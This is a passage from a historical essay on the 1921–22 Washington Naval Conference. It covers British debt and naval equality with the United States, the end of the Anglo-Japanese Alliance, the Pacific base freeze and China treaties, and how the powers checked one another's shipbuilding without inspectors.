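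The size of the fleets caused more trouble. In late March 1919 Admiral Wemyss, the professional head of the British navy, called on Daniels to discuss the second programme. Admiral Benson, his American counterpart, joined them, and the two admirals argued so bitterly that Daniels feared they would come to blows. Daniels maintained that world peace required the two navies to be equal. Benson said that British attempts to stay ahead would lead to war.

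Lloyd George used the League of Nations to pressure Wilson. To get the League's covenant through the Senate, Wilson needed it to protect the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers from interfering in the Americas. Lloyd George told Robert Cecil, his negotiator on the League, to block that clause until the Americans agreed to stop building against Britain. In April, Cecil and House agreed that the United States would abandon or modify the second programme and would not start any more of the 1916 ships until the powers had signed the peace treaty. In return, Britain would support the covenant. Britain was still ahead for the moment, but the United States kept the 1916 programme, which was large enough to end Britain's lead.

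### Why Britain would not build

The main reason was debt. Gamble puts the national debt at about £650 million before the war and almost £7,800 million in September 1919, when servicing it took two-fifths of tax revenue. Britain had lent its allies more than it had borrowed abroad, £1,741 million against £1,365 million. But £568 million of the loans had gone to Russia, whose new government refused to repay them, while Britain owed £1,027 million to the United States. A naval race would have pitted Britain against its largest foreign creditor. The economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to Maurer and Maurer, and the newspapers of Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere attacked warship building as waste.

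The Cabinet's best-known response was the Ten Year Rule. On 15 August 1919 the Cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. It also banned new naval construction and limited the navy to £60 million a year, when the navy had just asked for £171 million. A committee of ministers had worked out most of these terms four days earlier, with no one from the Admiralty present.

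Historians disagree about how much the Ten Year Rule mattered. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Gamble quotes, thought that the Treasury could block any proposal by declaring it contrary to the rule. Ferris (1987), in *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924*, argued that the rule had little effect in those years. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, also judges its impact minimal. The early budgets support Ferris. In November 1919 ministers accepted naval spending of £158 million for the year, much of it left over from the war, and approved £84 million for the next. In 1921 they funded a start on four battlecruisers despite the ban. The debt would have forced cuts even without the rule.

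The fleet was also ageing. Admiral David Beatty, who succeeded Wemyss in November 1919, argued in July 1920 that the total number of ships mattered far less than the number designed after the Battle of Jutland. He said Britain therefore needed to begin four capital ships in 1921 and four more in 1922. In June 1920 Hansard (1920) recorded Long's forecast that, if both countries kept to their programmes, the United States would have sixteen capital ships with 16-inch guns in 1925 and Britain would have none.

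Ministers doubted that Britain could win a naval building race against the United States. Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, saw "little doubt" that the Americans would outstrip Britain because of their superior resources. He was judging American industry more than the American navy, which was in poor condition. In November 1919 the navy had 107,400 of its authorised 177,500 men, and Lord Grey, the British envoy in Washington, reported that it would need at least a year to become efficient.

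Britain also had reason to accept equality because it wanted American goodwill. Lloyd George had sent Grey to Washington in September 1919 to explore a naval agreement. Grey's instructions included a promise that Britain's naval plans for the following year would not treat the United States as a possible enemy. Wilson was too ill to see him, so the talks waited for a new president. At the meeting of the Empire's prime ministers in London in the summer of 1921, Jan Smuts of South Africa urged close cooperation with the United States. The self-governing dominions were unwilling to pay a significant share of the Empire's defence. American opinion also affected the future of Britain's alliance with Japan. But goodwill probably mattered less than money, since it had not stopped the Cabinet from funding the four battlecruisers in March 1921.

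### The Admiralty and the ten-year gap

In July 1921 the *Daily Express* reported that a strong group of ministers was trying to delay those battlecruisers, and that Beatty and Winston Churchill were in a minority that wanted to build them at once. Beatty reportedly warned that without them the British navy would be third in the world by the end of 1924.

Since October 1919 the Admiralty had been telling ministers that they must either start new ships or persuade the Americans to limit theirs, and Beatty had repeated this advice in January 1920. When Hughes offered to scrap the American programme, Beatty could therefore accept equality and most of the scrapping, although he objected to the building holiday.

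Beatty wrote that the war had already stopped most capital-ship building for five years, and that it "almost broke the armament firms of the Country". Ten more years without building would require large subsidies, which would eat into the savings, and would end in a rush of "feverish building". Hughes's timetable would require Britain to lay down fourteen ships between 1932 and 1934, and Beatty told the delegation that British yards could not build fourteen at once even in 1921. The Admiralty estimated that keeping the industry going would cost £5 million to £6 million a year in subsidies, on top of some £30 million for armour-plate works. It wanted to build two ships every three years instead, which would also let designers improve protection against submarines and aircraft.

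Lloyd George rejected this on 15 November, three days after Hughes's speech. He cabled that the "sovereign virtue" of the holiday was that all capital-ship building would stop for ten years. He would rather pay subsidies than spoil the effect on world peace. He also used one of Beatty's arguments against him, reasoning that if new designs made older battleships obsolete, Britain would gain from a halt to them because it had many older ships.

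Balfour took the admirals' side and sent London two long telegrams on the dangers of the holiday. On 10 December Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain should definitely accept the holiday. He also suggested that the British and American admirals were working together to frustrate their governments. Beatty recorded his "utmost amazement" at the accusation and denied it. Balfour still thought that Japan's refusal to give up the *Mutsu* had destroyed the holiday in its original form, but he stopped trying to change the Cabinet's mind.

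Gamble thinks historians have overlooked that the Cabinet also held firm because it had lost faith in the battleship. German submarines had nearly cut off Britain's food in 1917, and British battleships could not protect merchant ships from them. In his November telegram Lloyd George called the existing battleships "costly, but obsolescent". Ministers accepted limits on battleships but refused any that would hamper building anti-submarine craft. This loss of faith explains their enthusiasm for the holiday well, but it explains their acceptance of equality less convincingly, since the same government had agreed only months earlier to pay for new battlecruisers.

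The Admiralty got some of what it wanted. The *Mutsu* settlement allowed it two new battleships, though smaller than the 45,000 tons or so it had wanted. Balfour gave way on their size after Hughes accepted the British method of measuring displacement, which the treaty adopted. A ship of 35,000 tons by that method was about 37,000 by the American one, and British designers could use the difference for extra protection.

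### Did Britain surrender its supremacy?

According to Gamble, most historians of the conference have attributed Britain's willingness to bargain away its naval superiority to economic weakness. McKercher describes how Britain adopted a one-power standard in 1920 and 1921, then accepted equality in capital ships and carriers in 1922 and in cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930. He attributes these steps to domestic politics, as governments faced unemployment, pressure for social spending and a strong disarmament movement.

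Other historians place the end of British supremacy later. Ferris, in *'It Is Our Business in the Navy to Command the Seas'*, calls 1919 to 1929 its last decade. Gamble also concludes that the navy avoided an obvious surrender in the 1920s. On this view, Britain conceded formal equality in one class of ship, kept its other advantages and stopped a race it could not afford.

The battleship figures give this second view only limited support. Britain's larger tonnage only offset the age of its ships, and the United States would have one more ship with 16-inch guns. Battleships also mattered more than other classes. In Hansard (1922) Leo Amery, by then First Lord, called the capital ship "the main standard of comparison" between navies. According to Braisted, in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, American officers wanted equality because they thought the United States should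 be prepared to fight Britain in the Atlantic.

Britain did have an advantage in smaller warships. In November 1921 it had about 502,000 tons of them, more than Hughes's abandoned cap on cruisers and destroyers would have allowed, and it went on building while the United States hesitated. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, Congress under President Coolidge authorised eight large cruisers but at first paid for only two, while Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. That ratio seems too high, because Japan was also building many cruisers and submarines, but Britain was certainly well ahead of the United States.

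But much of this cruiser strength was already committed to protecting trade. Britain imported its food by sea, and the Committee of Imperial Defence, the Cabinet's advisory body on strategy, argued that the length of its trade routes should determine how many cruisers it needed, regardless of how many other navies had. A large merchant fleet earned money and trained sailors, but the navy had to protect it. Britain's share of world merchant shipbuilding had also fallen, from 58.7 per cent in 1909–14 to 35 per cent in 1920.

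Britain did better on bases. The United States agreed not to strengthen Guam or the Philippines, while Britain kept the right to fortify Singapore, though it still had to build the base there. The Royal Navy also looked for advantages that the treaty did not limit. The historian Joseph Moretz writes that the navy worked to improve its tactics, which it could do without interference from the Cabinet or the Treasury.

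Whether equality was a good bargain for Britain depends partly on what Congress would have done without a treaty. If Congress had refused to pay for the 1916 ships, as Harding's advisers feared, Britain might have kept its lead without conceding anything. But several of those ships were more than half built, and the British government could not safely assume that Congress would abandon them. Britain would have had to spend heavily during a slump to match them.

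The second view therefore fits the 1920s better, but Britain did not keep its cruiser advantage for long. It tried to preserve that advantage at the 1927 Geneva talks, claiming it needed 70 cruisers against 50 for the United States, but the talks broke down. In 1930 it accepted limits that almost closed the gap. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) gives the British allowance as 15 heavy cruisers and 192,200 tons of light ones, and the American as 18 heavy cruisers and 143,500 tons. If every heavy cruiser weighed the maximum 10,000 tons, Britain could have about 342,000 tons of cruisers and the United States about 323,500, a British lead of roughly 6 per cent.

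## What political settlement came with the naval limits?

The naval treaty was part of a wider bargain over the Pacific and China. In the Four-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands, and Britain and Japan gave up their alliance. In the Nine-Power Treaty, the powers with interests in China promised to respect its independence. The naval treaty itself contained the base freeze, which stopped the United States and Britain from building new bases near Japan. Neither of the other two treaties required its signatories to act against a state that broke it. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, no other signatory used force or sanctions.

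The fleet limits would have been hard to accept without these terms. If the alliance had continued, Britain and Japan together would have had 840,000 tons of capital ships against 525,000 for the United States. Japan would not readily have accepted 60 per cent of American tonnage without the base freeze. The United States wanted a promise about how Japan would treat China because it was leaving Japan the strongest power in East Asia.

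### The end of the Anglo-Japanese Alliance

Britain and Japan had signed their alliance in 1902, mainly against Russia, and renewed it in 1905 and 1911. It was due for renewal again in 1921. By then the Foreign Office thought Japan "aspires to the hegemony of the Far East", according to Erik Goldstein's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's collection. British ministers were still reluctant to end the alliance. Lord Curzon believed it gave Britain some control over Japanese ambitions. Balfour warned the Empire's prime ministers in the summer of 1921 that ending it might turn "a faithful friend into a very formidable enemy" while Britain was unprepared. Renewal would also postpone the cost of enlarging Britain's Asian dockyards and oil stores.

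Hughes had told the British informally that he viewed renewal in any form "with disquietude". Canada, which had most to lose from a quarrel between Britain and the United States, took the same side. Its prime minister, Arthur Meighen, argued that the reasons for the alliance had disappeared since 1911 and that Americans would see renewal as a challenge, according to the Press Association's *Opposed to Alliance*, a cable of June 1921. Australia and New Zealand worried more about keeping Japan friendly. The prime ministers looked for a wider agreement that would include the United States rather than simply dropping the alliance, so Library and Archives Canada gives Meighen a little too much credit when it says he argued successfully against renewal.

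In July the British ambassador in Washington reported that the Americans would probably act on naval limits if the powers could also agree on the Pacific, and a single conference took up both subjects. Balfour drafted a three-power pact to replace the alliance and gave it to Hughes just before the conference opened. The Foreign Office had already pointed out that such a pact, without the alliance's military clauses, would be "merely a declaration of policy" and "somewhat anodyne". Hughes later added France to the pact.

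The four powers signed the treaty on 13 December 1921, the day Hughes, Balfour and Katō Tomosaburō agreed what would happen to the *Mutsu*. In *The Pacific Treaty between the United States of America, the British Empire* (1921), they agreed to respect one another's rights over their islands in the Pacific. If two of them had a dispute over those rights that diplomacy could not settle, they would invite the others to a joint conference. If an outside power threatened the islands, the four would "communicate with one another fully and frankly" about what to do, jointly or separately. The treaty would bind them for ten years, after which any party could leave on twelve months' notice.

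The Four-Power Treaty did not oblige its members to fight. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, named this as an essential difference from the Anglo-Japanese Alliance, which had carried military obligations. The treaty at first covered Japan's home islands, but the Japanese government wanted them left out, and a supplementary agreement removed them in February 1922.

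The alliance was to end when the four governments ratified the new treaty. They did so on 17 August 1923, according to the UK Parliament's record of the *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Japan, and the United States* (1921). The naval treaty took effect the same day, so the United States was never bound to naval equality with Britain while Britain was still allied to Japan.

### China and Shandong

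Since 1899 the United States had asked other powers to accept an "Open Door" in China, meaning equal trading rights for all foreigners and no partition of the country. The powers had agreed only informally. On 6 February 1922 the five naval powers, Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and China put the policy into a treaty, printed as *Treaty between the United States of America, Belgium, the British Empire, China* (1922). The eight foreign powers promised:

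- to respect China's sovereignty, independence and territory;
- to give it the fullest opportunity to develop a stable government;
- to support equal opportunity for every nation's trade;
- not to exploit conditions in China to seek special rights at the expense of friendly states.

They also agreed not to support arrangements between their citizens that would create spheres of influence, areas where one country's firms had exclusive opportunities. China promised not to discriminate between foreign countries on its railways.

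Part of this was a smaller concession by Japan than it looked. Hughes told Stimson in 1932 that the American delegate Elihu Root had drafted the treaty, and that he himself had quietly added a promise Japan had secretly made to the United States in the Lansing-Ishii agreement of 1917. That promise became the fourth in the treaty.

Article VII was the only provision for dealing with a breach. If any party thought a situation involved the treaty, the powers concerned were to have "full and frank communication". The treaty created no court, penalty or duty to help China. It took effect on 5 August 1925, when the last ratifications arrived, almost two years after the naval limits did.

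The conference produced one quick result for China, a settlement with Japan over Shandong province. Germany had leased part of the province for 99 years in 1898, and Japan had captured the territory in 1914. The Treaty of Versailles gave the German rights to Japan, and China refused to sign it. At the conference, Chinese and Japanese delegates negotiated directly, outside the formal sessions, with American and British representatives in the room. Salmond reports that Japan agreed to give up the leased territory, withdraw its troops and return the Shandong railway in exchange for the value of its interest. China had wanted much more from the conference. A separate treaty let it collect more customs revenue but left foreign powers partly in control of its tariff, and the conference referred foreigners' immunity from Chinese courts to a commission.

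### The base freeze

Article XIX of the naval treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. It listed the places where they had to leave fortifications and naval bases as they were on the day of signing.

| Power | Covered | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Guam, the Philippines, the Aleutians and its other Pacific islands | Hawaii; islands close to the coasts of the United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
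| British Empire | Hong Kong; Pacific islands east of 110° east, including the Cook Islands and Western Samoa | Singapore; islands close to Canada; Australia and its territories; New Zealand |
| Japan | The Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Ōshima, Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores | The home islands |

Singapore was exempt because it lies at about 104° east, six degrees outside the British line. The freeze also applied to any Pacific islands Japan acquired later. The former German islands Japan already governed for the League of Nations were not on the list, but the League's terms banned bases there. Americans later accused Japan of fortifying them.

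In the places covered, the three powers could not build new bases or fortifications, strengthen coast defences or expand their facilities for repairing and maintaining warships. They could still replace worn-out guns and equipment. The limit on repair facilities mattered as much as the ban on forts, because a fleet needs fuel and dockyards near where it fights. Salmond explained that the restrictions were meant to stop any of the three from reducing its "effective distance" from the others' territory.

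The critic whose article Teaching American History reproduces reckoned that, without a base further west, the American fleet could operate no more than about 2,000 miles from Hawaii. That left it about 1,300 miles short of Guam, and Manila is another 1,523 miles beyond Guam. Japan's main naval bases were less than 1,400 miles from both Guam and the Philippines. He expected Japan to take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks of the start of a war, and the United States to need about three years to fight its way back to a base in the region.

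Those estimates were fairly accurate. Japan captured Guam within days of entering the war in December 1941 and Manila within a month. American forces recaptured Guam in August 1944, two years and eight months after losing it.

The distances explain how 60 per cent could be enough for Japan near home. Japanese planners had wanted 70 per cent because they assumed an attacker could reach the western Pacific ready to fight, but the freeze left the American fleet without the bases to do so. The United States and Britain also had other oceans to guard. If either kept six of its fifteen permitted capital ships elsewhere, it could send only nine, as many as Japan was allowed.

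The same distances protected the United States. A Japanese fleet had no base from which to support an invasion of Hawaii or California, although the critic noted that Japan was building submarines able to cross the Pacific and return without refuelling. Japan could still raid Hawaii, as its aircraft carriers did in 1941. The freeze made it very hard for either navy to win a war in the other's home waters, but it left Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong exposed. This was awkward for Britain, whose Naval Staff had insisted before the conference on safeguarding Hong Kong.

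The critic called the outcome "virtually complete disarmament by the United States in the Far East" and dismissed the argument over 60 or 70 per cent as a distraction from Japan's real aim. He was right that the freeze mattered more to Japan than the extra ten percentage points. He was less convincing about what the United States had lost, since by his own account it had only begun to build its bases there. The freeze lapsed with the naval treaty at the end of 1936, but in 1939 the House of Representatives still voted down money to develop Guam's harbour.

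### Manchuria and Stimson's letter

On the night of 18 September 1931 the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria, began seizing the region without authority from the government in Tokyo. It then occupied all of Manchuria and set up a puppet state, Manchukuo. In January 1932 Japanese and Chinese troops began fighting in Shanghai.

On 7 January, Stimson told both governments that the United States would not recognise any arrangement that violated the treaties on China and affected American rights. He then tried to organise a joint protest under Article VII. On 12 February he sent a draft to the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, according to the State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1932). Britain did not join him, so he made the case alone in a public letter of 23 February to William Borah, chairman of the Senate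 Foreign Relations Committee. Borah had sponsored the Senate's call for naval cuts before the Washington conference.

Stimson's letter, which he circulated in the State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Shanghai (Cunningham)* (1932), described the 1922 agreements as "interrelated and interdependent". Stimson wrote that the United States had given up its lead in battleship construction and left Guam and the Philippines without further fortification partly because of the promises in the Nine-Power Treaty. He argued that nobody could discuss changing those promises without also considering the American concessions that depended on them. He was hinting that if Japan ignored the treaty, the United States might build ships and fortify islands again.

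Stimson was right about the politics of the bargain, but he described a closer link with China than the negotiating records show. When Katō Tomosaburō asked for the base freeze in December 1921, Hughes tied it to the naval proposal and the four-power pact, and did not mention China. The American invitation, however, had made naval limits depend on a common understanding about the Far East. The legal link was weaker still, because the naval treaty did not release a party from its limits if another broke the China treaty. In peacetime, the United States therefore remained bound until the end of 1936.

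The letter had little immediate effect. Hansard (1932) records that when a member of the Commons asked what Britain would do about it, Anthony Eden, a junior Foreign Office minister, replied that the government had already made its attitude clear. Stimson proposed no economic or military measures. Japan kept Manchuria, and the battleship limits continued for another five years. The powers had needed a political settlement to agree on the limits, but a serious breach of that settlement did not immediately end the limits. Japan did not give notice that it would leave the naval treaty until December 1934.

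### Brussels, 1937

Full-scale war between Japan and China began in July 1937. In November the parties to the Nine-Power Treaty met in Brussels under Article VII, but Japan refused to attend, arguing that the conflict lay outside the treaty. The naval limits and the base freeze had already expired, so Stimson's threat to withdraw American concessions no longer applied.

President Franklin Roosevelt told the American delegate, Norman Davis, that the powers needed a practical way to check Japan if they were to avoid an eventual clash with it. But Davis's instructions did not provide for discussing "positive methods of pressure", according to his *Report of the United States Delegate to the Conference at Brussels* (Davis, 1937). Roosevelt suggested repeatedly inviting Japan and trying to mobilise public opinion.

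On 15 November the conference adopted a declaration regretting Japan's refusal to talk. Italy voted against it, and Norway, Sweden and Denmark abstained, according to *Declaration Adopted by the Conference at Brussels On November 15, 1937*. Nine days later the delegates reaffirmed the treaty's principles, urged both sides to stop fighting and suspended their meetings "temporarily", but they never resumed them. Davis counted among the conference's achievements that it had shown Japan was unwilling to accept conciliation.

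### Was the settlement sound?

The settlement's defenders can point to nearly ten years in which it worked. It ended an alliance that divided Britain from the United States, got Japan out of Shandong and made the fleet limits acceptable to three suspicious navies. Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's collection, writes that the international order of the 1920s ran on the North American economy like equipment on a battery, and fell apart when the battery ran dry. On this view the terms were reasonable, and the Depression destroyed the conditions they needed. Japan's government was also at least partly sincere in 1922. Shidehara Kijūrō, who told the conference that no one denied China's "sacred right to govern herself", was foreign minister when the Kwantung Army attacked, and he tried to contain it.

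Critics saw the weakness before the treaties took effect. The American writer of April 1922 described East Asia as an experiment in "relying merely on agreements", because only Japan would have strong forces there. Goldstein and Maurer write that Manchuria exposed the "flimsiness" of the arrangements. The Soviet Union, which bordered Manchuria, had not signed them. Harold and Margaret Sprout published the first serious history of the conference in 1940. According to May's summary, they concluded that its makers had relied too much on hope and that later agreements would need policing.

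The critics are more persuasive about China than about the Pacific islands. The freeze gave the United States and Japan a practical reason to leave each other alone, because each would have had to fight far from its bases. It gave Japan no such reason to keep its promises to China, and it made those promises harder to enforce by keeping American and British fleets at a distance. A stronger treaty might have promised sanctions, but the American government probably would not have agreed to that in 1922, since it was unwilling to threaten sanctions even after Japan took Manchuria.

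## How did the powers check one another without inspectors?

None of the naval treaties gave a country the right to inspect another's ships or dockyards. Each power reported its own new construction, and the others compared those reports with what they learned from newspapers, published budgets, naval attachés and spies. These sources were good enough for counting battleships but much less useful for finding out what a ship weighed, although the treaties mainly limited weight.

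### Reports on new ships

Under the 1922 treaty, a power that replaced a capital ship or aircraft carrier had to tell the other four promptly:

- which old ship the new one would replace;
- when its government authorised the new ship;
- when it laid the keel, the first part of the hull;
- the planned standard displacement, with the length and width at the waterline and the draught, which is the depth of the hull under water;
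- when it completed the ship, with the final displacement and dimensions.

A treaty member whose shipyards were building a warship for a country outside the treaty had to report the dates of the contract and the keel-laying, along with the same measurements it reported for its own ships.

A ship's dimensions gave rivals a rough check on its weight. Thirty-five cubic feet of seawater weigh about one ton, so a ship's displacement in tons is about the underwater volume of its hull in cubic feet divided by 35. A box with the length, beam and draught of the American battleship *Washington* (624, 97.5 and 30.5 feet) would displace about 53,000 tons. The ship was designed to displace about 32,600 tons, or 61 per cent of that, because its hull tapered. A foreign officer who knew the dimensions but guessed 66 per cent would have overestimated the displacement by about 2,400 tons. The check also depended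 on the owner reporting the draught honestly.

The reports did not have to mention guns, armour or speed. They also left out cruisers, which the powers built in large numbers during the 1920s under a 10,000-ton ceiling. The London treaty of 1930, as reproduced by NavWeaps, filled part of this gap by requiring reports on new cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also applied the rules for standard displacement to all surface warships and set a separate displacement measure for submarines. A government that doubted a report could complain through its embassy, but it could not demand to see the ship.

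### Scrapping and the end of the *Washington*

The rules for scrapping were much more detailed. Each power could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time. If it broke a ship up, it had to remove or destroy the engines, boilers and armour, and all the plating of the decks, sides and bottom. From 1931 France and Italy could also keep two old battleships each for training, if they destroyed the conning towers, the armoured posts from which officers commanded in battle.

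In the first six months the owner had to remove the guns, ammunition, revolving parts of the turrets, radio equipment and aircraft platforms. It also had to remove either the engines or the conning tower and side armour. Much of this work was visible from outside the ship, and reversing it would have meant a long stay in a dockyard.

Ships that were to serve until a replacement was ready were disabled on a separate timetable. The owner had to start disabling the old ship by the day it completed the new one. A navy might have kept both by leaving the new ship slightly unfinished, so if completion was late, it had to start disabling the old ship within four years of laying the new one's keel.

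The battleship *Washington* is an example of how the rules worked. A shipyard in Camden, New Jersey, launched it on 1 September 1921, but the treaty let the United States complete only two unfinished ships of its class, and the *Washington* was not one of them. Work stopped on 8 February 1922, when the ship was 75.9 per cent complete. This was two days after the signing and eighteen months before the treaty took effect.

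In November 1924 the navy tested weapons on the nearly finished hull, which the treaty required it to give up. Two torpedoes and three bombs exploded nearby and left it leaning by only three degrees, and 400 pounds of TNT set off on board did not sink it. Two days later the navy dropped fourteen 14-inch shells on it from 4,000 feet, and only one penetrated. The battleships *New York* and *Texas* finally sank it with gunfire on 26 November, less than three months before the deadline of 17 February 1925. The navy concluded from the tests that the deck armour of its existing battleships was too thin, and this helped it design better ships.

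### Budgets, newspapers and attachés

Building a battleship took about three years and a large workforce, and the work was usually done in the open. Legislatures had to approve the money, so new ships appeared in public budgets and debates before work began. Newspapers reported keel-layings and launches, and reference books such as *Jane's Fighting Ships* listed the ships every year.

Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, added details that the press missed. They talked to officers and shipbuilders and asked to visit dockyards, often in exchange for similar visits at home. Governments also used spies and codebreakers, although the Japanese telegrams that the Americans read in 1921 revealed Tokyo's bargaining position rather than the work in Japanese shipyards.

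*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), collects evidence that governments trusted these sources. A British official wrote in 1921 that the Admiralty would soon hear "from one source or another" if someone started building a battleship or a submarine. At the Washington conference, the French argued that a country could hardly lay a keel "without the world knowing it". In 1932 the Admiralty told the Cabinet that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns.

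The powers were a little too confident that they could track one another's shipbuilding. In 1921 Leo Amery counted two Japanese battlecruisers as under construction before Japan had laid them down. His error overstated the Japanese fleet, which is less dangerous to a treaty partner than missing a ship.

Weight was harder to check. Standard displacement was a ship's weight with its crew, ammunition and stores on board but no fuel. Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship was ever in that condition, so its owner had to calculate the figure. A foreign observer could only look at how deep the ship sat in the water. A cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide sits roughly an inch deeper for every 60 tons added, so one that was 1,000 tons over the limit would sit about 17 inches deeper. But it might also carry 2,000 tons of fuel, so from the quayside an overweight ship with half-empty tanks looked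 much like a lawful one with full tanks.

The Admiralty accepted that spies could miss small excesses but thought a large one "would be readily detected". That claim is doubtful. Jon Hoffman, a US Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, writes that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, nearly a third of the permitted maximum.

Armour thickness and a navy's plans for a ship after completion were also hard to judge from outside. An attaché could count a cruiser's guns without learning that its designers had left room to replace them with bigger ones.

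### Proposals for inspectors

The League of Nations considered inspection as part of a treaty covering armies, navies and air forces. France wanted international supervision, mainly because it feared German rearmament. The United States, which took part in the talks but was not a League member, opposed it. In February 1927 the Evening Post's *Qualified Support* (1927) reported that Washington favoured publishing statistics on arms production but would refuse international control of American factories.

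That spring Hugh Gibson, the chief American representative on the League's Preparatory Commission, cabled home the argument he planned to make. He thought the best treaty would state the limits and leave enforcement to each government's "good faith", and he intended to cite the Washington treaty as a successful example. He argued that any attempt to "control, direct or spy" would create mistrust, though League members could still set up supervision among themselves. Gibson was right that the powers had scrapped their ships without inspectors. But the treaty had been in force for less than four years, and the building holiday had left very few new battleships to check.

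Britain's delegate, Robert Cecil, wanted every country to publish enough about its fleet to remove the danger of surprise. But in private, British ministers in the late 1920s were prepared to tell the League only as much about their military programmes as they normally told Parliament. Gibson reported that in May 1929 France's delegate withdrew the demand for supervision for the time being and promised proposals for exchanging information instead.

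Inspection came up again at the League's disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932. The Admiralty objected that inspectors would find out how weak Britain was. In a memorandum to the Cabinet, which Coe and Vaynman quote, it warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. In 1933 the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspection would show the French how little that promise was worth.

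American officials had a similar worry. Coe and Vaynman quote one view that visits "would lose us more by the information we might give out" than the United States would gain. In particular, Americans did not want Japan to learn too much about their defences in the Philippines, which the base freeze prevented them from strengthening.

Under President Roosevelt, the American government changed its position. On 22 May 1933, Norman Davis offered to take part in "effective, automatic, and continuous supervision" (*Address Delivered by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1933). A few days later, he accepted the French plan for supervision but not a duty to help enforce the treaty, according to a press report, *Exclusion of America*.

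Under the terms set out in a U.S. State Department telegram of June 1933, which Roosevelt approved, inspectors could examine government-owned weapons at any time, in use or in storage, and private stocks in warehouses or in transit. They could not watch the manufacturing. Germany left the conference that October, so the other powers never tested the offer. In July 1934 Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that there was no general agreement on any form of supervision, although no government had explicitly rejected the principle (Hansard (1934)).

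### Advance notice in 1936

The London treaty of 1936 had no inspectors either, but it required much fuller reports before construction began. The reports mattered more than they had in 1922 because the new treaty set limits on each battleship but not on the total size of any fleet, so early warning partly replaced the old caps.

Under the text reproduced by NavWeaps, each party had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year, with the number of ships in each class and their largest guns. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, it had to send the ship's details, including displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed, fuel, guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft. If it made an important change before starting work, the four months began again. It could not lay down a ship it had left out of its programmes. Every January it had to report important alterations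 to its existing ships, and it had to give four months' notice before any alteration that would move a ship into another class.

The other governments had to keep these reports confidential until the sender published them. Even with that protection, governments did not have to report the thickness of armour. The waiting period also disadvantaged countries with fast shipyards more, since their rivals had four months to respond before work began. The signatories valued the system enough to add a protocol expressing their hope that it would continue after the treaty expired.

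Japan had not signed the 1936 London treaty, so once the 1922 and 1930 limits lapsed at the end of 1936, it no longer had to report anything, and its navy hid its new battleships as well as it could. Two of the treaty's provisions dealt with countries outside it, and applying them took very different information. The 14-inch limit on battleship guns would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by 1 April 1937, and everyone could see whether they had. But a party could exceed the 35,000-ton limit on battleships only in response to an oversized ship that another country had built, bought or authorised, so it had to know what Japan was doing.

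In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether it was building battleships above the limit. Japan declined to tell them, and later that year the three powers raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They had guessed correctly that Japan was building something larger, but not how much larger. The *Yamato*, laid down in 1937, was well over 60,000 tons when finished. Japan also kept the true calibre of its 18-inch guns secret into the war, although the Admiralty had thought in 1932 that there could be no real doubt about the size of a ship's guns.

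### Why inspection was so hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman use the interwar treaties to support a general theory of arms control. An agreement has to give each side enough information to know that the other is complying, but inspectors who can see whether a base contains forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they cannot agree on inspection and can limit only the weapons that each can watch from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this argument to monitoring the computing power used for AI.

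Their model also shows when outside observation is enough. Leaving aside the cost of the weapons and any discount for future benefits, an agreement can hold without inspection if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other power detects an unfinished one. S is the largest reward the other power can offer for compliance, and G is what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than being caught. The left side is therefore the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

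If a secret battleship had a 1 in 36 chance of completion in any month, and rivals had a 50 per cent chance of discovering it, the agreement would hold unless G was more than about 18 times S. If a country could convert civilian aircraft into bombers with a 50 per cent chance of success each month and only a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the agreement would fail once G was slightly more than S. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why slow, conspicuous construction made battleships easier to limit.

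The theory explains the lack of naval inspectors well. The powers could count one another's battleships without them, and British and American officials feared the kind of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. The theory also helps explain why the powers did not limit aircraft, since they could not reliably separate military production from civilian. Inspection was possible, as Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament in the 1920s, but Germany had accepted it as a defeated country.

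The theory explains less well which warships the powers limited. Cruisers were nearly as easy to count as battleships, yet the 1922 treaty did not cap their number, because France and Britain refused a cap in view of the fleets they thought they needed. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap cruisers without any new means of inspection. Roosevelt's 1933 offer also suggests that the American government no longer thought inspection too risky, as long as inspectors stayed away from the production lines.

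## Who exceeded the limits, and by how much?

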